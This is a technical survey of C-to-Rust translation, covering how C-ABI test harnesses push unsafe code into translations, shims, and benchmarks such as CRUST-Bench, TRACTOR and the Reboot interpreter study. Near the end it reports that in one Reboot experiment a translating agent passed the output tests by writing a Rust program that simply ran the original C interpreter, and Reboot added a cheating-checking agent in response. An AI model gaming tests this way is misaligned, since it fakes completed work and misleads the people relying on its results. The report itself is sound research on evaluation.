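The byte-buffer library is so small that its exported functions contain all of its logic. In a larger library, most of the code is in internal functions that no C program can call, and a C-ABI harness does not settle what types those functions use. Suppose the header also declared `size_t bytebuf_lines(const bytebuf *b)`, which counts the newline characters in the buffer, and an internal function did the counting. A translator could write that function in either of these ways:

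```rust
unsafe fn count_lines_c(b: *const CByteBuf) -> usize {
    let (mut lines, mut i) = (0, 0);
    while i < unsafe { (*b).len } {
        if unsafe { *(*b).data.add(i) } == b'\n' { lines += 1; }
        i += 1;
    }
    lines
}

fn count_lines(bytes: &[u8]) -> usize {
    bytes.iter().filter(|&&c| c == b'\n').count()
}
```

`count_lines_c` copies the structure of the C code and contains four unsafe operations: it reads `len`, reads `data`, computes an address and reads the byte there. `count_lines` contains none, but the export needs two in order to call it:

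```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn bytebuf_lines(b: *const CByteBuf) -> usize {
    let buf = unsafe { &*b };
    if buf.len == 0 { return 0; }
    let bytes = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(buf.data, buf.len) };
    count_lines(bytes)
}
```

The harness requires at most these two operations, however much code `count_lines` calls. It makes the ones in `count_lines_c` more likely but doesn't require them. After a translator writes `*const CByteBuf` in a signature, the easiest next step is to pass the same pointer on, and every function that receives it then needs its own unsafe operations.

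Okhravi and colleagues count unsafe operations with a modified Rust compiler, but their count does not distinguish the operations the harness required from the rest. They write that it takes higher-level reasoning to decide whether an exported function only converts types and calls safe code, or also contains program logic. In at least one team's translation, an unsafe exported function repeated the logic of a safe internal function instead of calling it, so the harness can only have tested the unsafe copy.

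Intel's IDEAS translator puts `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of every translated module. If a module does not compile, the translator tries again, up to a set number of times. The functions that provide the old C interface are separate, and Intel states that in many cases they must use unsafe blocks.

### What people change when they may change signatures

A study of people who translated C by hand gives some idea of what fixed signatures rule out. In *Translating C To Rust*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned one of eight C programs to each undergraduate on a computer security course. Most of the students had hardly used Rust before. They had 20 days to translate the program into Rust that behaved the same and contained no `unsafe`, and they could use any tool, including C2Rust and language models. The 33 students, out of 73, who let the researchers analyse their work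 produced 31 final translations that compiled, all in safe Rust.

For the functions that students kept, Li and colleagues compared the Rust signatures with the C ones. The last two columns are averages per translation:

| Program | Kind | Lines of C | Translations | Similar signatures | Dissimilar signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `csplit` | executable | 322 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| `expr` | executable | 451 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
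| `fmt` | executable | 415 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| `join` | executable | 472 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| `printf` | executable | 375 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| `test` | executable | 536 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| `shoco` | library | 388 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| `urlparser` | library | 437 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

In total, the students changed about 20 of 25 signatures in the two libraries and 25 of 59 in the six executables. A C-ABI harness would have ruled out any of these changes to an exported function. It would also have rejected some signatures counted as similar here, for example if a student replaced `char *` with `&str`.

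The comparison is based on only two libraries, and the counts include internal functions, whose signatures a test harness does not constrain. The students' translations also behaved differently from the originals. When Li and colleagues generated new inputs with a fuzzer, an average of 68% of the tests showed a difference, though in some of these the Rust version stopped on an invalid memory access where the C version continued. The study therefore shows that people who write safe Rust want different signatures, especially in libraries, but not how much unsafe code they would have written if they had kept the C signatures. Unsafe code can spread beyond the exported functions for four reasons.

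### Structs whose fields C code reads

C code may read the fields of a public `bytebuf` directly, so they must be correct whenever a call returns. The library therefore cannot keep its state only in the safe `ByteBuf`, because Rust does not guarantee that type's layout.

An exported function can still turn the fields into a slice or a `Vec` when the call begins and write them back before it returns, so all the code in between is safe. This is harder if a public struct contains pointers to other structs. If the header declared the buffer as a linked list of blocks, each with a public `next` field, the whole list would have to exist in C's form between calls. Li and colleagues also looked at uutils, a mature Rust rewrite of the GNU command-line tools, whose version of `csplit` uses a `Vec` where the C program uses a linked list. If that list had a public `next` field, the developers would have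 had to convert it at every call to use a `Vec`.

If the header hides the fields behind an opaque handle, the Rust library can store the data in any form. Many translations keep the C struct anyway. According to *Automatic C to Rust Translation*, a wiki page by the software vendor emmtrix, C2Rust leaves structs and pointer fields as they are so that the memory layout stays compatible with C. Changing the layout of a struct that never leaves the library would not affect C callers.

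### Two pointers into the same memory

C arguments may overlap in ways that Rust references forbid, as when a program appends a buffer to itself with `bytebuf_append(&b, b.data, b.len)`. Suppose the buffer holds 32 letters "a" at address 0x1000. The outcome depends on `cap`:

| Step | `cap` is 64 | `cap` is 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | `src` = 0x1000, `n` = 32 | `src` = 0x1000, `n` = 32 |
| Growth | not necessary | `realloc` moves the bytes to 0x2000 and releases 0x1000 |
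| Copy | 32 bytes from 0x1000 to 0x1020 | 32 bytes from 0x1000 to 0x2020 |
| Result | 64 letters "a" | 32 letters "a", then whatever is now at 0x1000 |

If the buffer has a capacity of 32, the allocator may overwrite the first 16 bytes of the old block with its own records before the copy reads them. In that case, the buffer contains 32 correct letters, 16 meaningless bytes and 16 more correct letters. If there is free space after the old block, `realloc` may extend the block in place, and the result is correct.

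A careful C developer can make appending a buffer to itself work for every capacity. If `src` lies inside the buffer, the function saves the offset of `src` from `data` before calling `realloc` and adds it to the new address. The call is then legitimate, and a harness may test it.

Suppose the Rust export converts both pointers to references and calls the safe method `append(&mut self, src: &[u8])`. A caller in safe Rust could not pass the buffer's own bytes as `src`, because the compiler rejects `buf.append(&buf.bytes)`, but no compiler checks the two addresses that come from C. When the `Vec` grows, it moves its bytes and frees the old memory, which `append` then reads through `src` even though the method contains no unsafe code. The C developer's trick does not help, because the memory behind a reference parameter must stay valid until the function returns.

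The translator can solve this by passing raw pointers down to the copy, but that makes more of the library unsafe. To keep `append` safe, the exported function can instead copy the 32 bytes into a temporary `Vec` first. It can also compare the addresses, which needs no unsafe operation, and handle an overlap with `extend_from_within`, a safe method that appends part of a `Vec` to itself.

Overlapping pointers also occur inside C functions, where the harness has no influence. The C version of `fmt` centres a line of text with two pointers that move through the same characters. Li and colleagues explain that a Rust version cannot keep this control flow and also turn every pointer into a reference. The students solved such problems by dropping a pointer that Rust's types made unnecessary (25 translations) or by working on a copy (13 translations). They could have done the same under a C-ABI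 harness, because both pointers in `fmt` are local variables.

### Pointers kept between calls

A C function may store an address and use it again in a later call. Suppose the library also had a function `bytebuf_wrap(bytebuf *b, const uint8_t *src, size_t n)`, which makes the buffer refer to the caller's bytes instead of copying them. The natural type in Rust would be:

```rust
struct View<'a> {
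    bytes: &'a [u8],
}
```

The lifetime `'a` lets the compiler check that the bytes exist for at least as long as the `View` does. A C caller provides no lifetime, and `from_raw_parts` returns a slice with any lifetime the surrounding Rust code requires, even `'static`, which means the entire run of the program. If the C program then frees the bytes and calls the library again, safe functions in the core read freed memory. A struct with a raw pointer avoids declaring a false lifetime, but every function that reads the bytes must then perform an unsafe operation or receive a slice from a function that has performed one.

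The `urlparser` library in the user study had a bug of this kind. It stored a pointer to the caller's URL string, so a later call such as `url_data_inspect` used freed memory if the caller had already freed the string. All the students who translated the library copied the string, and the C project's fix also made the library own its data. An exported function with the original C signature could make the same copy, so this fix does not require changing the interface.

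The C program can also keep an address. After `uint8_t *p = b.data`, it may keep using `p` until the buffer has to grow. A Rust library that moves the bytes to new memory on every call would break this program but pass any test that reads `data` again after each call.

### Copying data in and out

Copying avoids most of these difficulties. The exported function copies the C data into Rust types, the safe core works on them, and the exported function writes the results back. The extra time hardly matters for a function that a program calls once on a small input, but it can be enormous for the byte buffer. If a C program appends a million bytes one at a time, and each call copies the whole buffer in and out, the library moves about 10¹² bytes in total, which takes about 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. The exported `bytebuf_append` shown earlier moves about two million bytes for the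 same task, because it copies old bytes only when the buffer's capacity grows.

The C program and the core also no longer share data. If the core keeps its own copy between calls to save time, that copy won't include any byte the C program later writes directly to `b.data[0]`.

Li and colleagues timed the most faithful translation of each program. Five of the eight ran faster than the C version, and the slowest took about 40% longer. This suggests that safe Rust with occasional copies can be fast. The timings do not measure copying at a library's boundary, because they cover whole runs and the students could choose types that kept copies rare.

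Copying can also introduce mistakes. Schesch and Ernst compare two Rust translations of SPHINCS+. One copied only part of some data, for example 16 of 32 bytes, and failed 12 of the 128 build configurations. The other used a raw pointer instead, so all the bytes were available, and it passed every configuration.

### Unsafe code in ACTOR's translations

Schesch and Ernst's agent, ACTOR, receives different prompts for libraries and executables. Both include the instruction "Use safe Rust internally where possible". Only the library prompt requires a shared library, C exports for all public functions, the final symbol names, and the exact C signatures with types such as `*const c_char`. It therefore requires raw pointers in the exports, even where a reference type would work, but lets the agent decide how to write the internal code.

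Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with three off-the-shelf coding agents. The table gives the number of TRACTOR cases that passed and the share of unsafe code for each, with C2Rust for comparison:

| Cases | Kiro | Claude Code | Codex | C2Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery 1, synthetic | 85/85, 15% | 85/85, 18% | 84/85, 30% | 85/85, 57% |
| Battery 1, from real software | 38/38, 38% | 38/38, 44% | 38/38, 61% | 38/38, 33% |
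| Battery 2, synthetic | 31/42, 31% | 36/42, 41% | 36/42, 32% | 38/42, 76% |
| Battery 2, from real software | 42/44, 67% | 43/44, 78% | 41/44, 48% | 42/44, 76% |
| Perlin, a texture generator | 1/1, 0% | 1/1, 1% | 1/1, 5% | 1/1, 31% |
| SPHINCS+ | 128/128, 64% | 116/128, 25% | 44/128, 6% | 0/128, 73% |

The harness is the same across each row, so it cannot explain the differences within a row. For the real software in Battery 2, the translations made with Claude Code and Codex pass almost the same number of cases, but the former contain roughly 19,000 unsafe lines and the latter roughly 8,000. Much of the unsafe code was therefore avoidable. A lower share of unsafe code also does not always mean fewer unsafe lines. On the real software in Battery 1, C2Rust has a lower unsafe share than any version of ACTOR, but its output is three times as long as that of the Kiro version and contains far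 more unsafe lines.

Schesch and Ernst nevertheless attribute most of ACTOR's unsafe code to the harness. They counted 14,791 unsafe constructs in 56,258 lines:

| Cause | Constructs |
|---|---|
| Raw-pointer types in signatures and conversions | 5,957 |
| Pointer arithmetic | 3,931 |
| Conversions of C strings and pointers | 2,194 |
| Preserving the C ABI | 1,648 |
| Functions that read, write or copy through pointers | 527 |
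| Calls to outside C functions | 208 |
| Global variables that can change | 116 |
| All other causes | 210 |

They attribute nearly 2,000 of these directly to the harness, mainly the ones that preserve the C ABI. They attribute most of the others to it indirectly, because these occur where the code uses the exported symbols, but they don't report a measurement of this indirect effect. The C programs also contain a lot of pointer arithmetic, which an agent might reproduce under any harness. The largest group includes raw-pointer types in signatures, which safe Rust allows.

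Crown, a tool that converts raw pointers in C2Rust's output to safe references, changed nothing in either battery. Schesch and Ernst explain that its analysis could not alter the `extern "C"` signatures. The harness is only part of the cause, because C2Rust also gives such signatures to internal functions. Li and colleagues show an example from `fmt` in which a C function that no other file can call becomes an `unsafe extern "C" fn`.

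The share of unsafe code differs most between benchmarks. With Kiro, half of ACTOR's code for TRACTOR is unsafe, but only 1% of its code for CRUST-Bench, where the tests call Rust functions. When Farrukh and colleagues ran ORBIT on 24 CRUST-Bench programs, about 0.1% of lines were unsafe, and 22 programs passed their tests. However, CRUST-Bench also contains different C programs, supplies Rust signatures for the translator to fill in, and requires idiomatic Rust without the FFI, so the gap between benchmarks reflects all these differences.

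None of these studies isolates the effect of the harness. That would require translating the same C code twice with the same translator, once with C exports and once without, and comparing the unsafe operations outside the exports. Schesch and Ernst came close when they gave the library prompt to executable cases, but they report only pass rates for this experiment and do not separate their unsafe counts for libraries from those for executables.

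### Results of the TRACTOR teams

The published figures for the six TRACTOR teams mostly concern correctness. Farrukh and colleagues cite Lincoln Laboratory's first evaluation report, in which the teams passed an average of 82.2% of Battery 1, ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. Two of the six teams passed the executable version of `030_int_underflow`, and two passed the library version, so ORBIT's failure on the library version alone may be due more to ORBIT than to the harness. None of these figures measures how much unsafe code the teams wrote for libraries and for executables.

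Schesch and Ernst report that on libgit2, which is much larger, DARPA's evaluators judged that only one of six translators, ACTOR, produced anything close to correct. ACTOR's code also received the highest score for idiomatic style, 4.2 out of 5, against 3.6 for the next best. Under the scoring guide, code loses points for raw pointers where references would work and for unsafe code without a stated reason. However, the score covers the whole project and does not rate the exported functions separately from the core.

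### Hand-written drop-in libraries

Rust developers who write a drop-in replacement by hand also have to keep the C interface. zlib-rs is a Rust version of the zlib compression library. A C program stores the addresses and sizes of its input and output memory in zlib's public struct `z_stream`, and each call updates them. The exported functions of zlib-rs therefore have to use the struct's C layout and raw pointers. These functions are in a separate crate, `libz-rs-sys`, which calls the crate that does the compression. The compression crate also contains unsafe code, partly to use processor instructions that handle many bytes at once.

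rav1d, a Rust version of the video decoder dav1d, began as C2Rust output, which its developers then rewrote by hand to make most of it safe. It keeps dav1d's C interface and also its assembly routines, which make decoding fast. Calling those routines from Rust requires unsafe code, so rav1d would contain some even if no C program ever used it.

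## Can the tests call a safe Rust interface instead?

Tests written in Rust can call a translated library through ordinary Rust functions. The library then needs no C exports, so `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` can cover the whole crate. However, the C header does not determine the Rust names and types, so someone has to fix a Rust interface before writing the tests. For the byte buffer, the interface and one test could look like this:

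```rust
#[derive(Default)]
pub struct ByteBuf {
    bytes: Vec<u8>,
}

impl ByteBuf {
    pub fn append(&mut self, src: &[u8]) { unimplemented!() }
    pub fn take(&mut self) -> Vec<u8> { unimplemented!() }
}

#[test]
fn append_then_take() {
    let mut buf = ByteBuf::default();
    buf.append(b"hi");
    buf.append(b"!");
    assert_eq!(buf.take(), b"hi!");
    assert!(buf.take().is_empty());
}
```

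The macro `unimplemented!()` lets the code compile but panics if the program reaches it. The translator has to replace each use of it with a working function body. The test checks much the same behaviour as the JSON test vector shown earlier, but without raw pointers.

### What a CRUST-Bench task contains

Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *CRUST-Bench*, a benchmark of this kind, from 100 C repositories on GitHub. They looked for projects written entirely in C that allocate memory dynamically and come with build scripts and tests. They then removed near-duplicates, projects tied to one processor architecture and programs with graphical interfaces. The remaining projects include compilers, data structures, solvers and system utilities. They average 958 lines of C, and the largest has 25,436.

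Four of the researchers wrote the Rust interfaces by hand. For each project, they turned the C structs and enums into Rust types, wrote the function signatures, and left every body as `unimplemented!()` so that the compiler could check the interface without an implementation. The 100 interfaces contain 3,085 functions, 56% of which take references. The researchers then adapted each project's C tests to call these functions. This took about an hour and a half per project, and the first author reviewed all the results. Because an interface can compile and still be unusable, the team also implemented 20 projects and confirmed that their code passed the tests. On the 25 projects where they measured coverage, the C tests covered 67% of the code on average.

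A translator receives the C source, the Rust interface and the Rust tests. The prompt forbids unsafe blocks and calls to C libraries. Khatry and colleagues count a translation as successful if it implements the whole interface with the given types, compiles, and passes every test. They do not separately require it to be free of unsafe code, but no model used `unsafe` or unstable language features in more than 6% of the projects.

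Khatry and colleagues did not evaluate C2Rust because its unsafe output cannot match the safe interfaces. They also left out C2SaferRust because it uses unsafe code when it cannot satisfy an interface. C2SaferRust also fails TRACTOR's library cases because it changes the exported signatures, so neither benchmark can measure how well it translates a library's logic.

### Results on CRUST-Bench

Khatry and colleagues tested each model with a single attempt and with up to three rounds of repair. In one repair setting, the model saw only compiler errors, and in the other it also saw failing tests. The table gives the number of projects, out of 100, that passed:

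| Model | Single attempt | Repair with compiler errors | Repair with failing tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 | 29 | 40 |
| OpenAI o3 | 19 | 31 | 48 |
| OpenAI o1 | 15 | 28 | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 18 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 11 | 14 |

Some of the failures had little to do with Rust. In 34% of the projects, o3's first attempt left functions unimplemented, which Khatry and colleagues attribute mostly to limits on model output length. In 21%, it broke Rust's borrowing rules, for example by changing a value while another reference to it was still in use. Having the model repair its code using the compiler's error messages reduced the share of projects with borrowing errors to 2%.

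Newer models do much better. *Generative Compilation* (2026) reports that GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 solve around 80 of the 100 tasks on the first attempt, without compiler feedback. This is a rough count from a search for tasks that were still difficult, and the models may have seen parts of CRUST-Bench in training because it has been public since 2025. Still, the increase from 22 to around 80 suggests that a fixed safe interface is no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest models on projects of this size.

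Smaller models still do much worse. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) describes a system that uses open models with up to 33 billion parameters. At best, 27 of its translations compiled and 5 passed. Farrukh and colleagues ran CRUST-Bench's repair procedure with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger open model, on the 24 programs they used to evaluate ORBIT. Six of the translations passed.

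A fixed interface also makes it possible to test one file at a time. For the roughly 20 tasks that remained, *Generative Compilation* split each project into files and placed each generated file in a correct translation of the rest. This works because every file has to provide the types and functions that the others use.

### Translating the tests along with the code

A translation tool can avoid the manual work by translating the C tests as well. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with Rustine, a system tried on 23 C programs of 27 to 13,200 lines. Rustine first simplifies the C code, for instance by expanding macros and turning pointer arithmetic into array indexing. A language model then translates one function at a time, starting with those that depend on no others, and the test code goes through the same process. The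 model generates the Rust signatures as it translates, so the tests fit whatever interface it produces.

Dehghan and colleagues report whether the tests run and how many assertions pass. An assertion is a statement that makes a test fail if a condition is false, such as the `assert_eq!` line above. A test without assertions passes as long as the program doesn't crash or hang. In one of the projects, `ht`, eight tests contain only one assertion in total, so counting passing tests would greatly overstate the evidence.

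Counting assertions also shows when a translator has lost some. The C tests for `qsort`, a 27-line sorting program, contain 21 assertions. In the translations by C2Rust, Crown and Laertes (another tool that rewrites C2Rust's output), the tests executed only 10. All 10 passed, so without the original count the result would look perfect.

Rustine's translations all compiled, and they passed 1,063,099 of 1,221,192 assertions, or 87%. This figure needs some care:

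- It includes repairs by an experienced developer. Rustine alone passed every executed assertion in ten projects, but two of these had no executed assertions at all. The developer worked on the other 13 for 4.5 hours each on average.
- Two projects, `genann` and `lodepng`, account for almost 99% of the assertions. Nearly all the failures are in `lodepng`, where 77% passed. If each of the 21 projects with executed assertions counted equally, the average pass rate would be about 99%.

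The translated tests may also contain errors. Suppose a C test checks that `bytebuf_clamp(5, 10, 0)` returns 10. A model might translate the function with Rust's built-in `clamp`, which panics when the lower limit exceeds the upper one, and translate the test to expect a panic. The translation would then pass, although it behaves differently from the C code. Running the test on the original library would expose the error. A C-ABI harness can do this, but a Rust test can't unless someone writes additional code to connect it to the C library.

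Dropping the C exports does not remove all unsafe code. Rustine's 23 translations still contain about 3,400 unsafe lines. Half of these are in `libzahl`, a library for large integers, and four projects have none. Some of the unsafe code calls C libraries that have no Rust equivalent, such as the X11 window system.

### When is a Rust interface correct?

An interface can compile and still be impossible to implement. Suppose `take` had the signature `fn take(&self) -> &[u8]`. The C function hands over the bytes and leaves the buffer empty, but `&self` does not let the method change `bytes`, so no safe implementation with this signature can reproduce the C behaviour. A benchmark would count the failure against the translator.

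*&INATOR* (Chen, Coughlin and Bond, 2026) defines an interface as correct if some implementation in safe Rust can use it and preserve the C program's behaviour. An interface is precise if it also uses the simplest types with the least overhead among the correct choices. A C parameter of type `T *` might become `&T`, `&mut T`, `&[T]`, `Box<T>` or several other types in Rust, and the right choice depends on how the whole program uses the pointer.

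A translator could easily achieve correctness alone by using `Rc<RefCell<T>>` for every C pointer. `Rc` lets several parts of a program share ownership of a value and frees it when the last owner is gone. `RefCell` checks for conflicting access at run time instead of compile time, and panics if it finds a conflict. The combination can imitate almost any arrangement of C pointers, but it makes the code slower and harder to read, and values that own each other in a cycle are never freed. Chen and colleagues' definition allows both the panics and the leaks.

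Their tool, &inator, derives the types by converting the C code into logical constraints that express Rust's ownership and borrowing rules. A general-purpose solver then finds the types with the least overhead that satisfy those constraints. Chen and colleagues checked the tool's interfaces for five CRUST-Bench programs by writing safe implementations against them, and found all five correct and precise. The tool does not yet handle function pointers or variadic functions, and it took about seven hours on a program of 3,656 lines. For a library, it also needs client code that calls the functions, because the library alone does not show how callers use its pointers.

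For these five programs, the interfaces in CRUST-Bench and those from &inator are mostly the same. The table lists the main differences:

| Program | C code | CRUST-Bench | &inator |
|---|---|---|---|
| `leftpad`, pads strings | takes the size of the destination, `dest_sz` | omits the parameter | keeps it |
| `rbtree`, a search tree | passes nodes as `node_t *` | `Rc<RefCell<Node>>` for every such parameter | `&Node` or `Rc<Node>`, with changeable fields |
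| `rbtree` | marks missing nodes with a special `nil` node | uses `Option` | keeps the `nil` node |
| `amp`, encodes messages | `decode_arg` returns a copy of a string | returns a reference, `&str` | returns an owned type |
| `amp` | `decode` stores a pointer to the caller's text | takes `&str`, so it has to copy the text | takes an owned type that can be shared |

In `amp`, `decode_arg` returns a copy of the string, so a C caller can keep using the string after freeing the message. CRUST-Bench's interface returns a `&str` that points into the message, so the compiler rejects this use and the caller has to make the copy itself. If a C program changes its text after calling `decode`, the message changes too, whereas in Rust the message keeps the old text. Chen and colleagues accept that working implementations of both functions are possible, but these would copy data at different points from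 the C code. Whether the interface is correct therefore depends on whether a translation must preserve when data is copied.

CRUST-Bench's choices mostly bring the interface closer to what a Rust developer would write. Rust strings carry their own length, so a separate size parameter is redundant and could be wrong. `Option` forces code to handle a missing node, while C code can treat the `nil` node as real data by mistake. Returning a reference from `decode_arg` saves an allocation for callers that need the string only briefly. The node type in `rbtree` is harder to justify, because types with less overhead would work. Its advantage is that it is the same everywhere, and Chen and colleagues used it for many functions in their own manual translation before they saw &inator's result.

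These choices also limit what a test can check. Without `dest_sz`, no test can pass a size that is too small. A `&str` must contain valid UTF-8, so a test cannot pass the arbitrary bytes that a C string may hold. In the byte-buffer interface above, `append` returns nothing, so a test cannot check for the −1 that C returns when memory runs out. The compiler rejects any test that appends a buffer to itself. Some of these cases are C errors that Rust rightly makes impossible, but others are legitimate behaviour that the translated library no longer has to reproduce.

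### Hidden tests and C callers

A benchmark that tests translations through a safe Rust interface has to publish that interface, because otherwise the translator cannot know which names and types the tests will use. The tests themselves can stay hidden. CRUST-Bench also shows the translator the tests, so its pass rates do not measure behaviour on unseen inputs.

A published, hand-written interface also does part of the translator's work. Chen and colleagues point out that translation systems then don't have to choose the types, one of the hardest parts of moving from C to Rust. A CRUST-Bench score mainly measures how well a system fills in function bodies after someone else has made these decisions. A system that would have chosen a better interface gets no credit for it. Farrukh and colleagues ran ORBIT with the CRUST-Bench interfaces and also with interfaces it generated itself. The second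 setup is closer to the task facing the owner of a C library.

For that owner, the main drawback is that existing C programs cannot link to the result. The owner has to either translate the library and every program that uses it at the same time, or add C-callable functions on top of the safe interface. The original Rust tests would not cover these functions or any unsafe code in them.

### Tests that compare whole programs

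For a command-line program, a tester can run the C and Rust versions and compare only their output, as in TRACTOR's executable cases. The Rust version then needs no C exports, and the translator can choose all of its internal types.

In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025), for example, an agent must write entirely safe Rust and runs a script that compares the Rust program's output with the C program's. The evaluation includes 57 of 69 BSD command-line utilities, leaving out those that were too trivial to be useful, needed special privileges, or might have damaged the test environment.

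*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of testing to larger programs. An interpreter reads a program and runs it, so a test can be a short script with its expected output. The paper's system, Reboot, first removes features from the C interpreter step by step. For `mujs`, a JavaScript interpreter, this leaves a version that can only print fixed text. Reboot translates the smallest version into Rust and then restores the features in stages. Each stage is a complete program, so Reboot can run suitable tests on it before moving on.

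Reboot uses several agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost between about $460 and $1,780, and needed 1 to 11 short interventions by a person. None of the six translations contains an unsafe block:

| Interpreter | Language | Lines of C | Provided tests passed | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `awk` | Awk | 6,332 | 279/279 | 160/203 (79%) |
| `gnu-bc` | calculator language | 7,525 | 134/134 | 99/126 (79%) |
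| `wren` | Wren | 8,325 | 851/851 | 134/146 (92%) |
| `picoc` | subset of C | 8,486 | 154/154 | 139/200 (70%) |
| `mujs` | JavaScript | 17,090 | 187/187 | 163/218 (75%) |
| `pocketpy` | subset of Python | 23,271 | 83/83 | 125/203 (62%) |

Reboot used the provided tests during translation. One of the researchers created the unseen tests separately, with help from a coding agent, and ran them on the original C programs to confirm the expected outputs. For `mujs`, Wang and colleagues also used the official JavaScript conformance tests. The Rust version passes 84% of the 9,853 tests that the C version passes.

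The provided tests hardly distinguished good translations from poor ones. When Wang and colleagues turned off the removal of features and had the agents translate `mujs` in one piece, the result passed all 187 provided tests but only 36% of the unseen conformance tests. They ran each configuration only once on most programs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the staged approach scored higher on the unseen tests for every interpreter. The same problem can affect tests that call a safe Rust interface if the translator sees them, as it does in CRUST-Bench.

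Being free to reorganise the program helped Reboot avoid unsafe code. The C version of `mujs` has its own garbage collector, which finds and frees unused objects. The Rust version uses `Rc<RefCell<T>>` instead, so objects that refer to each other in a cycle stay in memory. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable where leaks are tolerable. Tests that compare only output would not detect the change unless the program ran out of memory.

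To see whether the safe translation was more secure, they put 20 known vulnerabilities back into the C version of `mujs` and translated it again. The translation eliminated 14 and turned four into less serious failures, such as a controlled crash. The other two, which let a script exhaust the stack, remained.

Comparing output does not in itself encourage safe code. C2Rust's translations of four of the six interpreters also pass all the provided tests, although each contains more than a thousand raw-pointer declarations. Reboot avoids unsafe code by having a separate agent review the translation and reject unsafe blocks. In one experiment with `pocketpy`, the translating agent wrote a Rust program that just ran the original C interpreter. Comparing output cannot distinguish such a program from a real translation, so Reboot also needs an agent that checks for cheating.

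### Why a library needs a driver program

A library has no command line and may print nothing, so to test it as a process, someone has to write a driver, a small program that reads input, calls the library's functions and prints the results. A driver for the byte buffer could accept commands such as `append hi` and `take`, and print the bytes and the byte count after each `take`. Wang and colleagues suggest that Reboot could handle libraries this way, although they tested it only on complete programs. They expect its staged approach to help less with libraries, because a library's functions tend to depend on each other less than the parts of an interpreter do.

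If the tester links a C driver to the Rust library, the library needs its C exports, and the driver is effectively a C-ABI harness. If the translator converts the driver to Rust together with the library, the exports are unnecessary and the translator can choose any interface between the two. But the converted driver may contain errors, and the tests check only what it prints. A translator could even move all of the buffer's logic into the driver and leave a library that no other program can use, and the output would still be correct.

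## Can a shim connect C tests to safe Rust?

A translator can write the library's core in safe Rust and add a separate layer of shims, which are functions that the C tests call. Each shim has the original C name and signature, converts the C arguments to Rust values, calls the core and converts the results back. The core can then use any Rust types, and `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` can cover all of it, because the raw pointers and export attributes are in the shims.

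The exported `bytebuf_lines` shown earlier is a simple shim because it only reads the buffer and returns a number. A function that changes its arguments needs a longer shim that also writes the changes back to the C program's memory.

### One append call through a shim

The shim below connects `bytebuf_append` to the safe `ByteBuf`. It uses the `CByteBuf` struct and the `realloc` declaration from the earlier export, and assumes that the core also has `ByteBuf::from`, which converts a `Vec<u8>` into a `ByteBuf`.

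```rust
unsafe fn copy_in(p: *const u8, n: usize) -> Vec<u8> {
    if n == 0 { return Vec::new(); }
    unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(p, n) }.to_vec()
}

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn bytebuf_append(
    b: *mut CByteBuf, src: *const u8, n: usize,
) -> c_int {
    // convert the arguments
    let mut c = unsafe { b.read() };
    let mut buf = ByteBuf::from(unsafe { copy_in(c.data, c.len) });
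    let added = unsafe { copy_in(src, n) };

    // call the safe core
    buf.append(&added);

    // write the result back
    let bytes = buf.take();
    if bytes.len() > c.cap {
        let data = unsafe { realloc(c.data.cast(), bytes.len()) };
        if data.is_null() { return -1; }
        c.data = data.cast();
        c.cap = bytes.len();
    }
    unsafe { ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(bytes.as_ptr(), c.data, bytes.len()) };
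    c.len = bytes.len();
    unsafe { b.write(c) };
    0
}
```

Suppose a C test appends "!" to a buffer that holds "hi" and has no free space:

| Step | Memory of the C program | Rust values |
|---|---|---|
| Call | `data` = 0x1000, `len` = 2, `cap` = 2 | none |
| Convert the arguments | unchanged | `buf` holds "hi", `added` holds "!" |
| Call the core | unchanged | `buf` holds "hi!" |
| Enlarge the C memory | `realloc` moves the block to 0x2000 | `bytes` holds "hi!" |
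| Write back | "hi!" at 0x2000; `data` = 0x2000, `len` = 3, `cap` = 3 | Rust frees its copies |

If the shim left out the final `b.write(c)`, the C program's struct would still contain the address 0x1000, which `realloc` has released. The shim copies `src` before it calls `realloc`, so a C program can append a buffer to itself.

The shim contains seven unsafe operations, while the direct export of `bytebuf_append` contained only four, so a shim adds unsafe code for such a small function. A shim is worthwhile only when the core is large, and even then it copies the whole buffer on every call.

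The shim also has to supply behaviour that the core lacks. `append` returns nothing, so the return codes 0 and −1 come from the shim. The shim can report a failed `realloc`, but if the core's `Vec` runs out of memory first, the program ends.

The shim builds a new `ByteBuf` for each call, so the C struct must hold all the state the core needs between calls. If a developer added a private field to `ByteBuf`, such as a running count of newlines, its value would be lost after every call. With an opaque handle, the shim could keep the Rust object between calls and would not need to copy anything.

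### Who writes the shims

A library with hundreds of public functions needs hundreds of shims, so translation systems generate them. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates in two steps. A language model first turns each C function into Rust that keeps the C signature and may be entirely unsafe, then rewrites this code as idiomatic Rust.

SACTOR translates the functions in order, starting with those that depend on no others. It links each new Rust function into the original C program in place of the C one, then runs the whole program's tests. If compilation or a test fails, the model receives the compiler errors or a log of the function's inputs and outputs and tries again, up to six attempts in total. Functions from the first step fit into the C program directly, but idiomatic functions need a shim.

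*LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which the model wrote every shim itself. The paper's example is a function that appends a number to a string. The shim converts the C string to a `&str`, calls the function, and returns the result as a new C string. It panics if the input is not valid UTF-8, and the C program must not release the returned string with `free()`.

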